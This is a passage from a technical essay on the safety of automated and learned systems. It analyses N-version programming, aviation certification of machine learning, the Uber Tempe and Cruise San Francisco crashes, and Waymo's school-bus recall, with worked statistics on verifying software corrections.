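Software engineers have argued about this assumption for decades because of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer follows the majority. Knight and Leveson tested it in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, each meant to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the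 results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of these inputs eight programs failed. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on all of them too. Program 20 failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, but it would have been useless as a backup for program 8.

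Four of the programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0 and 1 degree (1 and 0.99985) become equal when rounded to three decimal places. Others made a mistake when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. This is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and they forgot one of the two cases.

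Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that three programs taking a majority vote failed 0.004% of the time on average, about 18 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly 0.0001%.

Knight and Leveson wrote the reply mainly to Algirdas Avižienis, an advocate of N-version programming and later a co-author of the taxonomy of faults and failures. He blamed their result on casual programming by students and too little testing. They answered that their programs had failed less often than the programs whose failure rates his group had published. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, written with a method closer to the one Avižienis recommended, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson's case is stronger,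 although they acknowledge that their result may not hold for every application.

A camera network and a GPS monitor have much less in common than two programs written from one specification, so these figures do not predict how often a Simplex system will fail. But they can still share a weakness. Collins's edge detector, like TaxiNet, needs a visible centreline, and both could fail where another runway crosses. Collins also used the edge detector to reset the GPS estimate, so a wrong reading could cause an error in the GPS monitor, which otherwise does not depend on the camera.

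Paul and colleagues propose three cameras, each with its own network, and an alarm if all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row. They evaluate only one trained network for this role. If all three cameras use that network, darkness could lead to three similar wrong results without triggering the alarm.

AI has made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with this approach again. Versions written by one AI model could easily share more misconceptions than versions written by 27 students.

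### What aviation regulators ask of learned components

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers must show that a program does what its requirements describe and nothing else. They trace the code to the requirements and check that the tests exercise all of the code. Cofer points out that this does not work for a network, because no part of its source code corresponds to a particular requirement.

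The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks about the data and the learning process as well. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists questions for developers, including how they selected and labelled the data, whether the data represent the conditions of use, and how well the model copes with new and disturbed inputs. Developers should also explain how they will detect declining performance or changes in the data after release. TaxiNet's developers would have to account for the intersection, the shadow and the skid marks.

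EASA adds that a human "in the loop" needs suitable alerts, training and a workable way to take over. Torfah and colleagues assumed all of these for their simulated pilot.

Most of this is not yet binding. EASA published guidance on machine learning in March 2024 and proposed a new issue on 3 June 2026. In November 2025 it proposed formal specifications, NPA 2025-07, in response to the section of the EU AI Act that includes Article 10 on training data. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, this proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. NPA 2025-07 would not cover a version of TaxiNet that taxied without a pilot supervising it.

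The industry standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been developing it together since 2019 as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

Collins based its design on ASTM F3269, a drone standard for containing a complex function with a runtime monitor and a backup. According to Cofer, the aim is to persuade the US Federal Aviation Administration that developers could then improve the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. That would make it easier to retrain a network like TaxiNet, but safety after each update would depend on the monitor and the backup.

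## The Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023: misclassification followed by a fixed rule

The monitors tried on TaxiNet could override the network when its mistakes put the aircraft in danger. The cars in two serious crashes had no such check that worked in time. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 6 metres. In both cases the software misclassified something, then followed a fixed rule that treated the classification as certain.

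### Tempe, second by second

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the Tempe crash from the car's recordings. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving system, which had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The car was travelling in the right-hand lane after dark at about 45 mph (20 metres per second). The woman came from the left, at a place without a crosswalk.

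| Seconds to impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (radar) | none | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other (lidar, as in all later rows) | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane | none |
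| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | steer round it to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | no room left to steer round it, so withhold braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sound an alert and slow gradually |

The car hit her at 39 mph, having slowed only because it was approaching a planned right turn. The sensors had detected her in good time, from about 107 metres away. At full braking, the car could have stopped in 2.1 seconds.

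### Why the software kept losing her movement

Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". To predict where an object would go, it combined the object's earlier positions with a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to "other" objects and treated them as stationary.

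Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. Speed and direction can't be calculated from a single position, so 4.2 seconds before impact the software treated the object, which it had just classed as a vehicle, as stationary. By 3.9 seconds, the object had kept that class long enough to have a short history again, but the software used the goal it assigned to vehicles and predicted that the object would move along the left lane instead of across the road. The software discarded this history too when it next changed the class.

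Recognising her as a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians no explicit goal when they were away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

This was a mistake in the requirements, and Uber had the information to correct it. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely saw people crossing the road outside crosswalks. The drivers had also trained with motorised dummies that did this. As with the leg sensors on Mars Polar Lander, people in one part of the organisation knew about a condition that the software did not allow for.

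The NTSB does not explain why Uber discarded the history. One possible reason is that trackers sometimes confuse neighbouring objects, so keeping the history could give a pedestrian walking past a parked car the car's earlier positions. Schiaparelli's orientation estimate shows how much harm an old error can do if software carries it forward. But Uber's rule also discarded good measurements, because a lidar measures an object's position equally well however the software classifies it.

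### The same crossing with the history kept

An example with rounded figures shows how much the history matters. The car travels at 20 metres per second while the woman walks towards the centre of its lane at 1.5 metres per second. She is 7.8 metres from the centre 5.2 seconds before impact, and 6.3 metres from it one second later.

| At 4.2 seconds | History discarded | History kept |
|---|---|---|
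| Her sideways speed | unknown, treated as 0 | (7.8 − 6.3)/1 = 1.5 m/s |
| Her distance from the line when the car arrives | 6.3 m | 6.3 − 1.5 × 4.2 = 0 m |
| Prediction | no conflict | collision |

The car is then 84 metres away. To stop in that distance, it has to brake at 20²/(2 × 84), or about 2.4 metres per second squared, which is moderate braking. The calculation does not use her classification, so the warning is the same whether the software classifies her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other".

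Another remedy is to pass on several classes with their probabilities instead of only the most likely one. The next table shows this for the moment 2.6 seconds before impact, with made-up probabilities and no movement history.

| Class | Probability of the class | Chance that such an object enters the car's lane | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Other | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Vehicle | 20% | 5% | 1% |
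| Pedestrian | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 13% |

If the planner slows the car whenever the chance of a conflict exceeds 10%, it slows the car here, but a planner that receives only the word "bicycle" uses a chance of 4% and does not. At this point the car is 52 metres away and can still stop by braking at about 4 metres per second squared.

This remedy depends on other parts of the system being correct. If the programmers assume that pedestrians never cross outside a crosswalk, the 80% becomes zero, the total falls to 5%, and the car does not slow. The class probabilities can also be wrong. If the training labels marked everyone with a bicycle as a cyclist, the network might give "pedestrian" a probability of almost zero. Keeping the history is probably the more reliable fix for the Tempe crash because it relies on measured positions, but the two remedies work well together.

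### One second without braking

Uber's software had a special procedure for emergencies, which it defined by how hard the car would have to brake. The limits were a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a change in deceleration, called jerk, of 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required more than either limit, the software did the following:

1. It withheld braking for one second. During this time it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over. It gave the driver no alert.
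2. If the danger remained but braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, it braked up to the limits.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

Uber told the NTSB that it included the wait because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Step 3 is much harder to justify. Braking hard can still reduce the speed of impact when a car cannot stop in time, but the software was not designed to do this.

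In Tempe, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. A rough calculation suggests that if it had braked at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph, because at the permitted jerk the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. Removing the one-second wait alone would have helped only a little. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These figures ignore the car's slight slowing for the turn, which would lower both speeds.

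### Volvo's brakes and the safety driver

The Volvo came from the factory with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. In 17 of them, its emergency braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo had designed the pedestrian function. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, an ordinary XC90 either avoided the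 dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

In the simulation, Volvo's brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so most of the difference in outcome came from what each system did next. In Simplex architecture terms, Uber had switched off a simple automatic backup and relied on a person instead.

That person was watching a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. She looked up about one second before impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

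The investigators also cite extensive research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, especially when it seldom fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced its crews from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the videos of its drivers. Its emergency rule relied on the driver to respond, but the software gave no warning when it detected the danger. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

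### What Uber changed

Uber returned to public roads in December 2018 with several corrections. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It no longer withheld braking and would brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also put a second person back in each car and added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

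Uber then ran the Tempe crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact, avoiding the collision. This is good evidence that the combined changes would have prevented the crash that night. It is weaker evidence that keeping her tracking history helped, because the software also classified her correctly in this run.

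A more demanding simulation would force the classifier to keep switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and check whether the car still brakes. Engineers can inject this fault easily, as they can a brief false signal from a lander's leg, without having to guess which real object might confuse the network.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the wait. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, where a car needs far less distance to stop and has fewer reasons to brake hard. We can't infer from this result how often the new rules would have caused needless emergency braking at 45 mph.

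### San Francisco: a frontal collision classed as a side impact

Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation of the crash, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Exponent also worked for Cruise and relied on its data. Their account is still quite unfavourable to Cruise, and their description of the main fault agrees with what Cruise told the regulator.

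The crash began when a human-driven Nissan in the lane to the left of the Cruise car hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The table gives times relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise's software |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph | tracks both, and predicts that neither will enter its lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | classifies and tracks her only intermittently |
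| −0.25 | | detects that something occupies the space ahead, brakes and steers right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph | registers a collision at the side |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | records an anti-lock braking event |
| 1.78 | The car stops | |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again | begins to pull over |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion | records a traction control event |
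| 5.8 | The left rear wheel has turned by a different amount from the others | diagnoses a fault in the car and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the first contact only by requesting full braking at least 0.78 seconds earlier, at about the moment she landed. A human driver would probably have hit her too. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that led to a collision between them, but it did not predict where the collision might throw her. Braking earlier as a precaution would at least have reduced the speed of the impact.

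The car's movement after its first stop was avoidable. The software chose its response to a collision based on the type of object, the place of impact and the estimated severity. For a frontal collision with a person, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. It treated a side collision as less severe and responded with an "outermost lane stop", which meant finding a place to stop at the edge of the road.

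The software used the object's last tracked position to decide which part of the car had been hit. The woman was lying face down close to the front of the car, and the lidars that supplied this position could detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car instead of in front of it.

Cruise's software got the side of the impact wrong, whereas the fatal error in Uber's software in Tempe was a change of object class. Whether Cruise's software recognised the pedestrian as a person did not matter, because it treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user.

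The car had no need to move because it had already stopped in the outermost lane. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software classified the car's position as unacceptable. With a correct label, the car might well have stayed where it was, even with the collision misclassified.

### What the sensors had recorded of her

The car then moved about 6 metres (20 feet) with the woman underneath it and reached 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left-side wide-angle camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The anti-lock and traction control events were further signs that something was wrong, though a slippery road can also cause them.

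The car stopped because its wheels had turned by unequal amounts. The software interpreted this as a vehicle defect, which happened to require an immediate stop. Like the position check that Collins added to TaxiNet, this check detected an effect of the mistake without identifying its cause. It was triggered only after the damage had begun. According to a remark attributed to Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) or a full block to find a place to pull over.

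Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. A rule could imitate this by keeping the car still after any contact with something that might be a person, until the sensors or a remote operator had located them. Cruise had remote operators, but the car paused for less than a tenth of a second before moving off, too briefly for any of them to intervene.

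### The recall and its evidence

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect people underneath them or outside the area very close to them. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify this, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". California suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, partly because the company had not clearly told officials about the dragging, and Cruise paused its driverless cars two days later.

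Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 driverless systems and describes the fault as a misclassification of the collision as lateral. Cruise updated the collision detection software and stated that with the update the car would have remained stationary in the San Francisco crash. The filing does not explain what the update changed or mention the map.

The crash was rare. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates, from three weeks of work on driving records and simulations, that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. At one such collision per 10 million miles, a fleet has a 61% chance of driving that far without one, and at one per 100 million miles the chance is 95%. More test driving would therefore have been a poor way to find the fault.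 A simulation could have found it if someone had thought to include a person lying in front of the car.

There is also no record of how the correction performed in driverless cars on public roads. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise had ceased business and no longer had systems on public roads (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The correction in Waymo's recall over school buses has been tested much more thoroughly in traffic.

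### False alarms and the danger of stopping

Both companies had a real problem with rear-end collisions, which sudden braking may have caused. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many followed sudden braking. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) shows a clearer link between braking and these collisions. Cruise recalled 1,194 cars because they might brake unexpectedly when someone approached quickly from behind. NHTSA had received three reports of rear-end collisions of this kind, although Cruise presented data showing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers.

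Let *p* be the probability that a detected danger is real, *H* the harm from failing to brake for a real one, and *C* the harm from braking needlessly. Braking does less harm on average if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If failing to brake for a pedestrian is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should brake at any probability above about 0.1%. But about 999 of every 1,000 stops made at that threshold would be needless. As with the monitors on TaxiNet, rare dangers lead to many false alarms, which is the best argument for checking a detection before braking hard.

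The car should still act while it checks, because at 20 metres per second it travels 20 metres during a one-second check. Gentle braking during that second would have taken off some speed at little risk to anyone behind, and alerting the driver would have had almost no downside. Once the second was over, Uber's software had confirmed the hazard, so the risk of a false alarm was no longer a good reason to avoid braking hard. The NTSB similarly accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable, but objected to combining it with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable.

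Cruise's rule also had a sensible purpose, because pulling over after a minor collision with another car is usually better than blocking a lane. NHTSA (2022) had opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked too hard or became stuck in the road, because both made them "unexpected roadway obstacles". Passengers who get out of a stranded car into traffic are also in danger.

The same inequality applies if *p* is the probability that someone is under the car, *H* the harm from dragging that person, and *C* the harm from staying put. On a city street at night, a short stop with the hazard lights on is inconvenient and slightly risky, while dragging a person can kill. The car should therefore stay still even if *p* is small, and *p* is large when a pedestrian disappears from the sensors at the moment of impact. On a motorway *C* is much higher, because another vehicle could hit the stationary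 car at full speed. A car there might have to move to the hard shoulder on weaker evidence that nobody is underneath, so one fixed response for every road would also fail in some places.

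## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026: a software update, a recall and the incidents that followed

In autumn 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo traced the fault to a software update, installed a correction and filed a recall. Unlike Cruise, which closed before its correction could be tested on driverless trips, Waymo kept its cars on the road after the correction, but the incidents continued.

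An American school bus flashes red lights while children get on or off, and usually extends a stop arm, a small stop sign on its side. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while a bus shows these signals.

### A harmless rule and a new prediction

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software in its cars has features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. If a car waiting for a school bus appeared to be blocking it, the software could make the car drive on to clear the way. These features had existed for some time without causing cars to drive past stopped school buses, but the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus as obstacles to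 it, and they drove past.

Waymo does not publish the code, but the logic amounted to something like this:

```
if blocking_priority_vehicle():          // depends on prediction
    drive_on()
else if school_bus_signals_active():
    stay_stopped()
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, the first condition is true when the software estimates a more than 50% chance that the driver intends to move the bus. For a bus with its stop arm out, the old prediction method returns 10%, so the car waits. The new method returns 60%, so the car drives on. The new method may still be more accurate for traffic as a whole, and a team that tested prediction on its own could have recorded an improvement.

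The order of the two conditions was what Avižienis and colleagues call a dormant fault, and the change to prediction activated it. HAKUTO-R's altimeter filter failed in a similar way when ispace moved the landing site without changing the filter.

Waymo's correction stopped the software from putting the priority vehicle ahead of the duty to wait. In the simplified code, that means swapping the conditions:

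```
if school_bus_signals_active():
    stay_stopped()
else if blocking_priority_vehicle():
    drive_on()
```

This is a better repair than adjusting the prediction method until it returns 10% again, because the car now waits whatever the prediction is. However, the waiting car could block an ambulance that comes up behind it, and the repair works only if the software detects that the bus's signals are active.

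### From the first event to the recall

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on while the stop arm is out |
| 25 September | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and identify the behaviour |
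| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a hotfix, a correction outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix on the affected vehicles in stages |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo found the first event through its own field monitoring, and nobody had issued a citation for it. Waymo completed the hotfix eight weeks after that event. The company reported no collisions.

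NHTSA learned of the problem separately, from a media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A car without a safety driver came out of a side street and stopped beside a bus. The car then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

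The regulator may have influenced the decision to file a recall. On 24 November, a week after the hotfix was complete, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had fixed the software and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall. The Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later.

### The count in Austin

The school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to count violations itself. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 between 19 August and 14 November 2025. Even if all 12 citations in Waymo's filing came from Austin, seven of these violations are missing from it. Waymo may not have linked them to the fault, or they may have had another cause that the hotfix did not address.

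School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* gives some support for another cause. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign, which is consistent with the fault in the recall. But he also said that some passed without stopping first, which that fault explains less well.

In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD complained that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo told it on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the 19, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were not working.

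Waymo's assurance was premature, but the hotfix may not have been at fault for the five violations. All of them happened by 14 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the hotfix until the 17th, so some or all of the cars may still have had the old software.

The incident on 1 December is harder to explain, because every affected car had the correction by then. A district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* said the incident showed that the changes had not resolved the problem. The district had counted 20 incidents by 11 December, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

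The rate may have fallen despite the one violation in that period, but a few weeks in one city were not enough to tell. The district had been recording 1.5 violations a week, and there were about two and a half school weeks between 17 November and 11 December, excluding Thanksgiving week. At the old rate, about four violations would have been expected, and there was still about an 11% chance of one or none.

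### A wrong answer from Michigan

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the best-documented incident after the recall. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way initially stopped, as it should have. It was the first vehicle to do so, and three others then passed the bus.

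The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person who can advise a driverless car from a distance. While the car waited, a fourth vehicle went by. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms and the vehicle behind it followed, but there was no crash.

The hotfix could have worked correctly and still not prevented this violation. In the simplified code, it makes the car wait whenever `school_bus_signals_active()` is true, and the agent's answer apparently made it false. The mistake resembles a wrong label in a training set, except that it affected one car immediately rather than a model trained later. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause of the incident or why the agent gave that answer.

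A car can allow for the chance that such an answer is wrong. The braking rule from the previous section applies here too. If passing an active school bus is 1,000 times as harmful as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the chance that the signals are active exceeds about 0.1%. When the car's own cameras indicate flashing lights, an answer from an agent who is right 99% of the time could not bring the chance that low. Waymo could require a second agent to agree, or let the car wait until its cameras no longer detect the signals. The second option would block the road if the cameras were wrong, which is presumably why the car can ask a person.

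Two days later, another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on a route for children with special needs.

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the remedy was adequate and determine what caused the later incidents. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported that the remedy was complete. The article also mentions six violations recorded by schools in Atlanta.

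Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Bot Mutiny also notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential and that a query is not a finding. NHTSA may close the query or press Waymo for a new or wider recall.

The remedy could have worked even if most of the incidents came after it, because the period after it is longer. For example, if there were 20 violations in the 9 weeks before the remedy and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it, 60% would have come afterwards, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.8.

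Waymo's reply makes this explanation less convincing for the hotfix. If violations as well as citations stopped in March, the later incidents fell within roughly 15 school weeks, compared with about 9 weeks between the broad deployment in mid-September and 17 November. For most of the incidents to fall in the later period, the weekly rate can have dropped by at most 40%. The fleet was probably meeting more buses by then, so the rate per encounter may have fallen further. Even so, it seems that the hotfix left a substantial part of the problem in place and that any large improvement came from later changes.

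The absence of citations is also an imperfect measure, because the period since March includes the summer holidays and a citation usually requires a camera or a police officer. The first event in Waymo's chronology never led to a citation.

The NTSB is also examining the Austin incidents to develop safety recommendations. In a separate case that did not involve passing a school bus, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The NTSB also opened one, according to Bot Mutiny.

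### How many encounters would show a tenfold improvement?

Suppose each encounter with a stopped school bus ends in a violation with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no violations in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 encounters without a violation, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. This is the rule applied earlier to Amazon's test flights.

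To show that a correction reduced an old rate *p*₀ at least tenfold, the bound has to be no higher than *p*₀/10:

3/*n* ≤ *p*₀/10, so *n* ≥ 30/*p*₀.

Waymo's 12 citations fell within 51 days, or about 1.6 a week. The closest public figure for encounters is in Education Week (2026), which quotes Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, as saying that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means 5,000, the rate was about 1 citation per 3,000 encounters before the correction. The table shows how many encounters Waymo would then need for different numbers of violations after the correction.

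| Violations after the correction | 95% upper bound | Encounters needed | Weeks at 5,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 90,000 | 18 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 142,000 | 28 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 189,000 | 38 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 315,000 | 63 |

Waymo would need 18 weeks without a violation, which is half a school year. With two violations, it would need more than a full school year. The old rate is uncertain because it is based on only 12 events. If Waymo was unlucky that autumn and the long-run rate was only half as high, it would need about 35 weeks without a violation.

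The assumed 5,000 encounters a week don't affect the number of weeks. At 2,000 a week, the old rate would be about 1 in 1,200, and Waymo would need about 36,000 encounters, which again take 18 weeks. Outsiders need encounter counts only because the weekly number varies. It drops to almost nothing in the summer and grows as Waymo adds cars and cities. Without the counts, outsiders can't tell whether a rise or fall in violations comes from a change in the software or in the number of buses and Waymo cars on the road.

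In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked how remote agents decide whether a car may proceed. If Waymo supplied the counts, NHTSA can calculate the error rate per encounter, but no one else can check it because the figures are not public.

Assuming that the encounters are independent also overstates the evidence. All the cars run the same software, so a bus stop where one fails will probably cause trouble for others. A thousand encounters at the same few stops therefore provide less evidence than a thousand at different ones.

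Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. This claim is also impossible to check without the missing counts. Five other drivers passed the bus on 12 January, and School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in Austin. At 1.5 a week, Waymo's cars would account for about 54 in a school year, or 0.8% of that total. They would be better than average only if they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that meet a stopped bus.

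### Testing a correction

Waymo reports that the hotfix passed validation before release but does not describe the tests. An obvious test would be to replay the sensor data from 22 September through the new software and check whether the car would have stayed still. But the recorded car drove on, so once the new software keeps the car stopped, the recording no longer matches what the car would sense, and engineers have to continue the scene in a closed-loop simulation.

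Passing the replays shows that the corrected software handles the events that prompted the correction. Testers need to vary those events to find out whether it handles others. They could bring the car out of a side street, as in Atlanta, leave the lights on with the stop arm folded, make the bus wait for three minutes, or put an ambulance behind the car. For the incident of 12 January, they would also have to simulate a remote agent who gives the wrong answer.

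A regression suite is a set of such scenes, each with a required result, that every new release has to pass. The result is unusually easy to judge here, because the car must not move past a school bus until the signals stop. The suite has to run the complete software, because the prediction method and the rule about priority vehicles might each have passed if tested separately.

A few test scenes would probably not have revealed a failure. If the August release failed in 1 in 3,000 encounters, testers would need about 9,000 realistic, randomly chosen scenes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That number comes from the 3/*n* rule, with 3/*n* set to 1/3,000. A search like the one used on Apollo could need far fewer scenes if it scored each one by how close the software came to classifying the car as an obstacle to the bus.

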